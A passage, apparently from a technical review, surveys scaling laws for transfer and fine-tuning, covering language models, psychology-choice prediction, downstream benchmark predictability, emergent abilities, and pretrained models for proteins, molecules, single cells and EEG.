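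Here *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, *G* is the transfer gap and *E* is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The exponents α and β are different from the ones for Python. With unlimited pretraining, the first term disappears and the loss becomes *G* × *f*⁻ᵝ + *E*, so *G* sets how much is left for fine-tuning to learn.

In 750 runs, Barnett fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of one 2.8-billion-parameter model on small samples from five datasets. The gap was 0.166 for recent mathematics papers, 0.548 for a cat's genome, 0.595 for corporate emails, 1.305 for a statistics textbook and 2.570 for an encyclopedia of an invented world. By the last checkpoint, the pretraining term for the encyclopedia had shrunk to about 0.05. If the formula is right, only more examples from the invented world, not more pretraining, would have lowered the loss there much further.

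The genome's gap is small even though the model had pretrained mostly on text, which shows that *G* doesn't measure how alike two subjects are. Barnett attributes the small gap to the genome's high irreducible loss of 2.677, which suggests that the sequence contains little the model could learn from any source. Values of *G* are also hard to compare across datasets because the fine-tuning exponent β varies. For example, at *f* = 1,000, near the top of the range Barnett tested, *G* × *f*⁻ᵝ is about 0.11 for both the genome and the mathematics papers.

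Barnett suggests that larger models might have smaller gaps, but did not test this because varying model size as well was too expensive. The formula assumes that more pretraining never hurts, but Springer and colleagues found that it sometimes does in overtrained checkpoints.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, did vary size. They pretrained bilingual models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese, or to summarise news in several languages. They fitted

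*L* = *A* / (*X*ᵅ × *D_F*ᵝ) + *E*,

where *X* is either model size or the amount of pretraining data. The loss stays the same as long as *X*ᵅ × *D_F*ᵝ does, so doubling *X* is worth multiplying the fine-tuning data by 2 to the power α/β. For full fine-tuning on German translation, α was 0.52 for model size and β was 0.15. Doubling the model was therefore worth about 11 times the fine-tuning data. By the same calculation, it was worth about 5 times the data for Chinese translation and 7 times for summaries. Doubling the pretraining data was worth only 2 to 3 times the fine-tuning data.

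These figures support choosing a larger model over a longer pretraining run, but they don't measure transfer, because Zhang and colleagues had no baselines trained from scratch. The comparison may also slightly understate the benefit of more pretraining data, because they used checkpoints from partway through one run instead of complete shorter runs. They estimated the effect of model size from only four models, holding out the 16-billion-parameter model to test their predictions. Some predictions were poor, especially for Chinese, where the largest model's pretraining had been unstable.

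If the effects of model size and fine-tuning data multiply, as they do in this formula, a larger model helps most when labelled data is scarce, whereas if they add, it lowers the loss by the same amount however much data there is. The difference matters to a hospital with little data. Zhang and colleagues tried both forms. For model size, the multiplicative form had a lower average error on unseen results for German (0.0048 against 0.0079) and Chinese (0.018 against 0.022), but a slightly higher one for summaries (0.014 against 0.013). They chose the multiplicative form because its error was slightly lower overall. Their smallest fine-tuning set had 8,000 examples, so their results don't support either form at 200 examples.

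*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an additive law for vision, with separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues pretrained image transformers with 2.5 to 38 million parameters and fine-tuned them on four datasets. Error fell smoothly as each quantity grew, but some of the exponents are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the exponent linking model size to loss was 25.4, which means that doubling the model would shrink the size term by a factor of more than 40 million. Yang and colleagues suggest that the dataset's small images and few classes make performance jump. A simpler explanation is that four model sizes are too few to determine the exponent. One of the fine-tuning datasets was a subset of ImageNet, the kind of images the models had been pretrained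 on, so results on it are weak evidence of transfer to new material.

Researchers have also used the idea of effective data to choose fine-tuning examples. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates, for each subject in a mixture, how many of that subject's own examples the examples from other subjects are equivalent to. It requires this number to be smaller than the actual number of examples from the other subjects.

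Fine-tuning usually goes through a small dataset many times. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws for dense retrieval, which finds documents by comparing their representations with a query's, assume that a model sees each example only once. These laws therefore can't predict when repetition will lead to overfitting, or how low the loss can get before that happens.

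### Predicting human choices in familiar and new experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested whether larger models keep their advantage after fine-tuning. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune fourteen language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. The models learned to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions, what the participant had seen and their earlier choices.

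Oh and Gobet then tested how well the models predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments from Psych-101. They also tested the models on eighteen experiments from a second dataset, Psych-201, none of which had been in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the reduction in loss, in nats, from using a model ten times larger in the same family.

| Model family | Familiar, before fine-tuning | Familiar, after | New, before fine-tuning | New, after |
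|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the larger models' advantage in familiar experiments, but in new ones Qwen3 kept 88% of it and Llama-3 kept 84%. A gain of 0.104 nats means the larger model gave the participant's actual choice a probability about 11% higher on average, and a gain of 0.014 nats means about 1.4% higher.

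The advantage shrank in familiar experiments because fine-tuning helped small models more. It lowered the loss by 0.203 nats for the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.138 for the largest, which had predicted the choices better to begin with. After fine-tuning, the eight Qwen3 and Llama-3 models all had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 in the familiar experiments, compared with 0.788 to 1.033 in the new ones. A researcher who tested only new participants in familiar experiments could easily have concluded that model size didn't matter.

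This is good evidence that larger models generalise better after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning caused their advantage. In new experiments, the advantage existed before fine-tuning and shrank slightly afterwards. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the untuned version of the largest Qwen3 model in those experiments. The study also had no baselines trained from scratch, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from pretraining.

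In the familiar experiments, a higher adapter rank could make up for a smaller model. Oh and Gobet compared their models with Centaur, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. To match it, a model needed 8 billion parameters at rank 4, 3 billion at rank 8 and 1.7 billion at rank 16, while 0.6 billion was enough at rank 32 or higher. The smallest Qwen3 model at rank 64 had a slightly lower loss (0.513) than the largest at rank 4 (0.516). Oh and Gobet tested their models on the new experiments only at rank 16, so it is unclear whether a higher rank would also let a small model close the gap there.

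Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from raising the adapter's rank, with exponents between −0.0017 and 0.0044. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter model, using at most 100,000 examples, whereas Oh and Gobet had millions of choices. A larger adapter may help only when there is enough data.

As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the data from a sixteenth of Psych-101 to all of it, the largest Qwen3 model gained less each time (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats). Every subset contained all 160 experiments, so these gains measure the value of adding participants, not of adding more varied experiments. Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory of task diversity suggests that variety would matter more for transfer, and Oh and Gobet also expect that varying the experiments would be more informative.

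Oh and Gobet concentrated on Qwen3 and Llama-3 because the larger models in the other two families, SmolLM and OLMo, are also newer and accept longer texts, so comparisons within those families don't isolate the effect of size. The older SmolLM models lost 25.0% of trials because the sessions were too long for them, and the older OLMo model lost 39.6%, compared with 2.5% for Qwen3 and Llama-3. The Llama series isn't perfectly matched either, since its 8-billion-parameter model comes from an earlier release than the two smaller ones. Oh and Gobet didn't try full fine-tuning, which might change the results.

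### Why lower loss doesn't show that concepts are reused

A model's loss is an average over everything it predicts, so it can fall for reasons unrelated to the concept being studied. Python files contain English comments, documentation and function names. A model that already knows English would predict these better and appear to need much less Python training data, even if it had learned nothing useful about how programs work. Hernandez and colleagues don't report separate losses for the English parts and the code.

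Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data raised *k* and lowered α, but β stayed at 0.38. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that β depends on the model's design and the target data, not on the pretraining data. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that larger models transfer better because they extract more reusable concepts from pretraining data. If that were the reason, richer data should make extra size more valuable. But two mixtures are too few to rule the idea out.

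Oh and Gobet also tested their fine-tuned models on 27 familiar experiments with parts of the prompt removed or made vague. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their improvement over random guessing. When the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received were also replaced with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. So the models weren't just continuing a pattern in earlier choices, although the vague prompts were also unlike anything in their training, which may have made their predictions worse.

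They also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The predictions barely changed in the experiment where trials were independent, but did change in the one where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. The models had therefore learned when order matters in these two experiments, but they may have learned it separately for each one. Networks that learn every task separately, like those in Huang and colleagues' mathematical model, could give the same results and the same loss curves as a model that uses one concept of reward in every experiment.

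## Surveys of many tasks: how reliably larger models do better

People who use a model usually care about its score on a task, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score. Several surveys have pooled results from many models and tasks to see how closely loss and score are linked. Most have no baselines trained from scratch, so they measure how well pretrained models do but not how much of that is due to transfer. They are still useful evidence on how often a larger or better-trained model does better on a new task.

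### Where better pretraining stops helping

Abnar and colleagues pooled image models with 10 million to 10 billion parameters, most of which other researchers had trained for other purposes. They compared each model's accuracy on its pretraining task with its accuracy on new tasks, usually using a linear probe trained on 1 or 25 labelled images per class. They fitted

*e_D* = *k* × *e_U*ᵅ + *e_min*,

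where *e_U* is the error rate on the pretraining task and *e_D* is the error rate on the downstream task. Even if the pretraining error fell to zero, the downstream error would still be *e_min*. Ambiguous test images can't fully explain this remainder, because it changed with the pretraining dataset and with the number of labelled images.

Separate experiments increased the model's size, the amount of pretraining data and the number of passes through it. For a given downstream task, all three changes moved the results along the same curve relating pretraining performance to downstream performance. A larger model helped because it did better at the pretraining task, and once the curve had flattened, extra size added very little.

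The reason seems to lie in the upper layers. When the new task resembled pretraining, as ImageNet did, classifiers worked best on activations from the last layer, but for images of colorectal tissue, the fifth or sixth layer worked better than the last. Abnar and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off when the pretrained network lacks the fine-grained features a task needs. In such cases, better pretraining adds features for other tasks.

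A model sometimes has to do worse at pretraining to do better on a downstream task. Abnar and colleagues studied weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. Raising it beyond a certain point for the final classification layer lowered accuracy on the pretraining task but improved some downstream results. Their explanation is that stronger weight decay pushes information out of the final layer, which is replaced when the model is adapted, into lower layers, which are kept. The best setting varied between downstream tasks, so no single pretrained model was best for all of them.

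### Language models after fine-tuning

Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, fine-tuned small language models on nine tasks and checked whether error fell along a straight line as model size increased, with both on logarithmic scales. The line fitted well on four tasks, explaining more than 95% of the variation. It fitted worst on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where it explained 75% of the variation and larger models weren't consistently better.

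All three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples had poor fits, between 75% and 85%, which is discouraging for a hospital with only 200 notes to train on. Some of the scatter may be noise in the tests, since one of the three had only 408 test examples, and sampling alone would make a score near 80% uncertain by about two points. A shortage of training data can't be the only cause, because a question-answering task with 130,000 examples also had a poor fit (80%). Some of its questions had no answer, and when Ivgi and colleagues scored only the answerable ones, with a simpler metric, the fit rose to 92%. Their largest model had 85 million parameters, so the results may not apply to today's models.

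More pretraining can also make a fine-tuned model worse at its task even as its loss improves. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) varied the pretraining data of a three-billion-parameter model, keeping its size fixed, and fine-tuned checkpoints to translate. They scored the translations with measures such as BLEU, which counts overlap with a human translation. For English to French, pretraining on equal amounts of both languages improved the scores steadily. With English alone, the scores sometimes fell as pretraining continued, even though the loss on the translation data kept falling.

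Such reversals occurred when the fine-tuning dataset was relatively small and the pretraining data matched the task poorly. One likely reason the two measures disagree is that loss measures how well the model predicts each word given the correct preceding words, whereas BLEU scores a whole translation that the model has written itself. Zhang and colleagues fitted their translation laws to loss, so a larger model's advantage in loss may not bring an equal improvement in its translations.

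### Predictable averages and unpredictable tasks

The most optimistic survey is by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 language models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and tested them by prompting, without fine-tuning. To predict the error rate from the loss *L*, they used

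error = ε − *k* × exp(−γ*L*),

with ε, *k* and γ fitted to smaller models. They then predicted the results of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which took 20 times as much computing power to train as all the models used for the fit. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Task | Pretrained on RedPajama | Pretrained on C4 | Pretrained on RefinedWeb |
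|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.05% | 0.14% | 2.94% |
| OpenBookQA | 8.44% | 16.80% | 1.92% |
| LAMBADA | 14.39% | 15.01% | 16.55% |
| ARC-Easy | 5.21% | 28.96% | 26.06% |
| HellaSwag | 25.73% | 79.58% | 81.96% |

The average is predictable partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For a user with one task, such as a hospital, the rows for single tasks are a better guide. Even predictions of the average are somewhat fragile. When Gadre and colleagues left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one small model scored 10 points above chance.

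Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed all 46 tasks. They called a task predictable if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. They sorted the other 28 into five groups, according to whether the score got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, improved but with a lot of noise, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply.

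The 39% understates the share of tasks on which larger models do better, because models also improve on the noisy tasks and on those with a late rise. Many of the 46 tasks were also hard for models of this size, and a task can show no trend because every model is guessing. But choosing easier tasks doesn't guarantee a steady trend. The score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge and one of the 17 tasks in the average, changed direction as the loss fell.

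Trends also depended on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models pretrained on C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which asks how a described situation continues, the two groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when compared by C4 loss, and the C4 models looked better when compared by code loss. The C4 models are probably worse at predicting code than their general ability would suggest, so matching them on code loss pairs them with weaker RedPajama models.

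Details of the test also mattered. Another project, DataDecide, used ten of the same tasks but with different model designs, prompts and sometimes numbers of answer choices. CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in DataDecide. BoolQ, the same yes-or-no task that fitted badly after fine-tuning, showed no trend in DataDecide but did in Gadre and colleagues' data, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded one further task because a version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct. They acknowledge that the two projects may share other biases, and that better methods might make scaling more regular.

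### Replies to the 39% result

Researchers at Apple got much more regular results by controlling the conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they predicted accuracy *Q* directly from training compute *C*, without going through the loss:

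−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled *Q* so that random guessing scores zero. Across 12 benchmarks, predictions for training runs up to 6.7 times larger were off by an average of two percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on a set of mathematics word problems. They kept the training data and the tests fixed, and excluded scores within five points of chance from the fit. Lourie, Hu and Cho had shown that changing such conditions can change the trend, so the two results are compatible. A developer scaling up a known recipe can use the law, but a hospital can't use it to predict which of two published models will do better on its notes.

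Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed up the 39% paper with *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, in which they trained a small neural network to predict progress on 66 tasks instead of looking for one formula. From the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It used past accuracy and the model's predictions for individual tokens. A version that used past accuracy and the average of those predictions was less accurate on eight of the ten main benchmarks than one that used past accuracy alone. An average loss therefore seems to be a poor summary of what a model is learning. The network only forecast the rest of a run, though, which is easier than forecasting a larger model's performance from smaller ones.

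*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score a model could reasonably reach after further training, given the amount of compute used in pretraining. It does this by fitting the upper edge of the scores that models reach. A hospital, for example, may care more about this estimate than about the typical score.

Poor tuning may explain some of the irregularity in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't see a law. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate enough to predict the loss of larger models, up to 268 million parameters. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss,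 compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A survey that uses one set of settings for every size could therefore exaggerate the benefit of size.

The tuning result concerns pretraining loss, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues still cite the 39% figure for downstream tasks. To connect the two, they rely on earlier evidence that models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve of performance against loss on each of 12 test sets.

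If that holds generally, a larger model's only advantage is the lower loss it reaches, and a smaller model trained for longer could match it. But both studies tested models without fine-tuning them on the tasks. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, so two models with equal loss may not be equally good for the hospital to fine-tune.

### How a score can create a threshold

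In some surveys, small models fail a task almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) made such cases widely known. The word "emergent" suggests that something new appears at a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation based on how researchers score the answers.

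Suppose the hospital asks a model to extract ten facts from each note and counts an answer as correct only if all ten are right. If each fact is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.1%, so the model would probably get no answers right in a test on 200 notes. At 0.7 it is 3%, at 0.9 it is 35% and at 0.95 it is 60%. Steady improvement on individual facts can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough, because raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only about 3 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 32.

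Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. With two options, a model goes from wrong to right when its probability for the correct answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from multiple-choice or exact-match scoring.

They also tested the explanation on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Counting wrong tokens is a questionable measure of arithmetic, though. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

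Some thresholds remain when the scoring changes. In the 2022 paper, three tasks still showed a jump under measures that give partial credit, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo count one of these measures, a version of ROUGE, among those that can produce jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their models did no better than guessing on two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, they found the same threshold with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

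Even a continuous score can fail to show gradual progress if it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.02, with the rest going to words that aren't options. A better model gives each option 0.04. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but its share of the four options' total is still 25%, the same as guessing.

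Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters on a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated above 0.75 with pretraining compute. After they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the options, this was true of only 40%. Switching to the Brier score didn't help. So the continuous scores used by Du, Zeng and colleagues don't rule out gradual learning before the threshold.

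The choice of scoring method can't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites sudden changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during individual training runs. Averages can also hide jumps, since many abilities that each appear suddenly at different model sizes would add up to a smooth curve.

A jump in a score is therefore weak evidence that a concept appeared at that model size. In the hospital's test, models of every size could have represented denial well, with the larger ones only more reliable at each of the ten steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a jump survives a change of metric, prompt and subset of questions, and whether the mechanism inside the model has changed. To show that a concept emerged, researchers would have to measure its representation in models of many sizes and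 find it absent below the threshold.

### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

A model that has learned a general concept should do well on several kinds of unfamiliar data, but most studies test only one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used LoRA adapters and as few as 32 examples, though most of the reported scores come from models trained on 128 examples. They trained each model on one of two datasets and tested it on seven others.

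Larger models usually did better. After training on the dataset MNLI, OPT's accuracy on the similar dataset SNLI rose from 72.7% with 2.7 billion parameters to 86.8% with 30 billion. On PAWS, a test with differently constructed sentence pairs, it rose only from 46.3% to 48.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the OLMo2 models, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion one on six of the seven unfamiliar tests, while the 32-billion one did best on six.

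Models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, and this alone can make scores on different unfamiliar tests rise together. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect by predicting each checkpoint's score on an unfamiliar test from its score on the familiar data, then subtracting the prediction from the actual score. A checkpoint that was predicted to score 70% but scored 74% has a remainder of 4 points. They then checked whether checkpoints with a high remainder on one test also had a high remainder on another.

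Agreement between the tests followed no consistent pattern. Two tests could agree for one model and disagree for another, and agreement didn't become stronger with model size. If larger models relied more on a single general concept of what follows from what, unusually good checkpoints should do well across the tests, and this tendency should be stronger in larger models.

This is only modest evidence against such a concept. Improving the concept might raise scores on familiar and unfamiliar data together, and the method removes that shared improvement. Some models also scored close to chance on several tests, so those comparisons were mostly noise. The study covered one type of task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and couldn't rule out contamination. Still, for the hospital, good results on notes from one other hospital don't guarantee good results at a third, even with a larger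 model.

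## Scientific models and robots: where scale helps transfer and where it does not

Many sciences have plenty of unlabelled data but few labels, which is the situation pretraining is meant for. Public databases hold huge numbers of protein sequences and molecules, but measuring what a single protein does is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore pretrained models for proteins, molecules, cells, brain recordings, robots and simulated universes. Larger or longer-trained versions helped with some tasks but not others. The reasons are often easier to find than they are for language models, because scientists know a good deal about how the pretraining data relates to the task.

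### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Researchers usually pretrain protein language models to restore hidden or changed letters. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, ran 370 experiments to find out why this pretraining helps with other tasks. They froze transformers and convolutional networks with 38 to 650 million parameters and trained linear models on each layer's activations.

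They compared the results with three controls: a plain encoding of the letters with no network, the same network with random weights, and the pretrained network with its weights shuffled. Shuffling destroys what the network has learned but keeps the mix of large and small weights, so it tests whether pretraining helps only by giving the weights a sensible scale. If a task reuses what pretraining teaches, the pretrained model should beat all three controls, and its score should keep rising with larger models, deeper layers and longer pretraining.

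Of ten tasks, only the three tests of secondary structure (whether each stretch of the chain forms a helix, a strand or a loose coil) met all these conditions. On five other tasks, such as predicting a protein's melting temperature, pretrained models beat the controls, but deeper layers and longer pretraining didn't help. Most of the gain came from the first three to five layers, even in models with more than 30. Pretraining gave no benefit on the remaining two tasks, in which models trained on lightly mutated proteins and were tested on more heavily mutated ones.

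Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the pretraining task. To fill in a missing amino acid, a model has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together in evolved proteins, and those combinations reflect the protein's structure. They are less informative about melting temperature or how tightly a mutated protein binds. The scores could have been higher, since full fine-tuning of the same model designs usually did better. Full fine-tuning might also have shown a different pattern with size, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Their cut-offs for steady improvement were arbitrary, as they acknowledge.

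Performance on three of the five tasks in the middle group improved with model size. Li and colleagues suspected that a bigger network might help regardless of its weights, because some of its many activations will correlate with useful signals by chance. They tested networks of different sizes with random weights, and on two of the tasks these improved in about the same proportion as the pretrained ones. The gains on those two tasks are therefore not good evidence of better transfer.

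In *Scaling down for efficiency*, Vieira and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models. Versions with about 600 million parameters performed only slightly worse than versions with 6 and 15 billion, and larger models weren't reliably better, particularly when labelled data was limited. One likely reason is that larger models produce longer lists of activations, so a linear model has more weights to estimate from the same examples. This is the *k*/*m* term in Du and colleagues' bound. The tasks involved predictions about whole proteins, so the result doesn't cover secondary structure, which requires a prediction for every amino acid.

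Beyond a certain size, models get worse at predicting fitness, meaning how well a mutated protein works. Researchers often make these predictions without labelled data, using the probability the model assigns to the mutated sequence. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, found that for most proteins this works best when the model gives the original sequence a moderate probability. When that probability is very high or very low, nearly all mutations get similar scores, so the model can't separate harmful ones from harmless ones. Larger models tend to give natural sequences higher probabilities, which can take them past the useful range. The problem lies in using probability as a measure of fitness, so a larger model's activations might still contain the information, and a probe trained on labelled mutations might extract it.

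### Molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of symbols for its atoms and bonds, and train a model to fill in hidden symbols. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters and tested them on 36 chemical properties. They varied model size, the amount of data and training length one at a time.

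Increasing any of the three lowered the pretraining loss, but only increasing size tended to improve downstream results throughout the range tested. More data helped up to 2.7 billion tokens, after which results levelled off or got worse. When one model trained for four passes through the data, its downstream results peaked before the end of the first pass, after which fine-tuned scores levelled off and probe scores tended to fall. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower pretraining loss during this run was associated with worse probe scores.

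The model also got steadily better at filling in symbols in the downstream molecules, so unfamiliar molecules can't be the main reason its property predictions didn't improve. Sagawa and Kojima suggest that long pretraining fits the model too closely to its original objective. They tried two other predictors of downstream results, the curvature of the loss and the similarity between pretraining and downstream gradients, but neither was reliable. They recommend testing candidate models on a small validation set from the task itself.

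The experiments on data and training length used only a model with about 5 million parameters. Springer and colleagues found that extra pretraining harmed only the smaller of their language models, so a larger chemical model might also have kept benefiting from pretraining for longer.

### Single cells

Biologists want to predict how switching one gene on or off changes the activity of all the genes in a cell. Testing every gene in the laboratory is expensive, so they hope that models pretrained on millions of cells have learned how genes affect each other. One such model is scGPT, a transformer pretrained on measurements of gene activity in human cells.

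Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, compared fine-tuned scGPT with the same network trained from random weights. They trained ten models of each kind on each of three datasets and tested them on genes that had not been altered in the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in gene activity differed by an average of 0.004 between the two kinds of model (*P* = 0.89), so pretraining had no detectable effect. The statistical test pooled all three datasets, and differences between them could hide a small benefit, but an average difference of 0.004 would hardly matter even if it were real.

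The design of the network also contributed little. When Wong and colleagues removed the transformer layers and trained the rest of the network from random weights, the score changed by only 0.02 and training was about 20 times faster.

A method with no neural network beat scGPT by 0.10. It always predicts the average activity of the altered cells in the training data, whichever gene the experimenters altered. This works because cells with different altered genes tend to look very similar. A prediction may therefore look accurate but contain almost no information about the particular gene.

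Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, reached a similar conclusion with five pretrained models and two other deep networks. They fine-tuned the models on the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then tested them on 62 new pairs. Every model made larger errors than a baseline that adds the effects of the two genes. In separate tests on single genes absent from the training data, no deep network consistently beat a simple linear model or a baseline that predicts the average.

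Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested whether the pretrained models contained useful information by taking the list of numbers with which scGPT represents each gene and using it in their linear model. This worked at least as well as scGPT's own prediction layers, but not consistently better than using numbers calculated from the small training set. The linear model consistently beat every other method when its representation of each alteration was pretrained on similar experiments in another type of cell. Researchers can learn from data on undisturbed cells which genes tend to be active together, but not what happens when an experimenter switches one of them off.

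In their later review of methods for representing cells, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) note that recent studies have often found pretrained models no better than simpler methods. They argue that the field needs to settle what these models should be able to do, how to measure it and which baselines to use. The choice of metric matters. One metric measures whether the prediction for an altered gene resembles the true result for that gene more than the predictions for other genes do. The simple average can only score at chance, because it makes the same prediction for every altered gene. But Wong and colleagues also tried an average adjusted for the known effect on the altered gene itself, and on that metric too it beat every deep network they tested.

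*Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* takes the negative studies as evidence that size and pretraining alone don't produce generalisation on these tests. It doesn't conclude that pretrained models can't work. It recommends the training average as the decisive baseline when alterations have small effects, and the sum of the single-gene effects when experimenters alter several genes at once.

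### Brain recordings

Pretraining clearly helps with EEG, and larger models do better after full fine-tuning. *LaBraM at Scale* pretrained ten models on three collections of recordings. The table shows the average accuracy on 23 tasks after full fine-tuning, adjusted so that every class counts equally.

| Pretraining collection | 5.8 million parameters | 46 million | 369 million | 1.97 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
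| Quark (9 datasets, 25,067 hours) | 52.91% | 53.50% | 54.51% | 57.22% |
| Atom (521 datasets, 49,628 hours) | 54.74% | 57.07% | 57.37% | not trained |
| Molecule (505 datasets, 79,910 hours) | 55.34% | 56.70% | 58.02% | not trained |

Increasing model size about 63-fold, from the smallest model to the one with 369 million parameters, added 1.6 to 2.7 points. With frozen features, the effect of size was less consistent. In the Quark series, the 369-million-parameter model scored lower than the 46-million one (52.37% against 53.98%), although the largest model scored 54.33%. In the Atom series, the 46- and 369-million-parameter models scored almost the same.

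The smallest model reached 44.70% when trained from random weights, so pretraining added 8 to 11 points at that size. The researchers didn't train the larger models from random weights, so it is unclear whether those models' advantage comes from better transfer or from being stronger learners. The researchers also chose some training settings using test results, which probably makes all the scores slightly too high.

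Variety in the pretraining data may have mattered more than the number of hours. The smallest model scored 54.54% after pretraining on about 5,000 hours from Atom, compared with 52.91% after five times as many hours from Quark. Quark came mostly from one hospital's clinical recordings, while Atom covered many kinds of experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory of task diversity would predict this result. But the training settings also differed between the two collections, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

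As in chemistry, training for longer sometimes lowered the loss but made the model worse. The 46-million Atom model reached 59.05% partway through pretraining but only 57.07% at the end. The researchers estimate that the smallest model benefits from up to about 22,000 hours of recordings and the 46-million model from up to about 40,000. These estimates come from only 12 measurements, and runs with more data also trained for more steps.

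Even with these gains, pretraining isn't the best choice for every EEG task. On each of 23 tasks, the researchers compared their models with the better of two small networks trained from scratch. The 46-million-parameter Atom model won on 16, tied on one and lost on six.

### Robots

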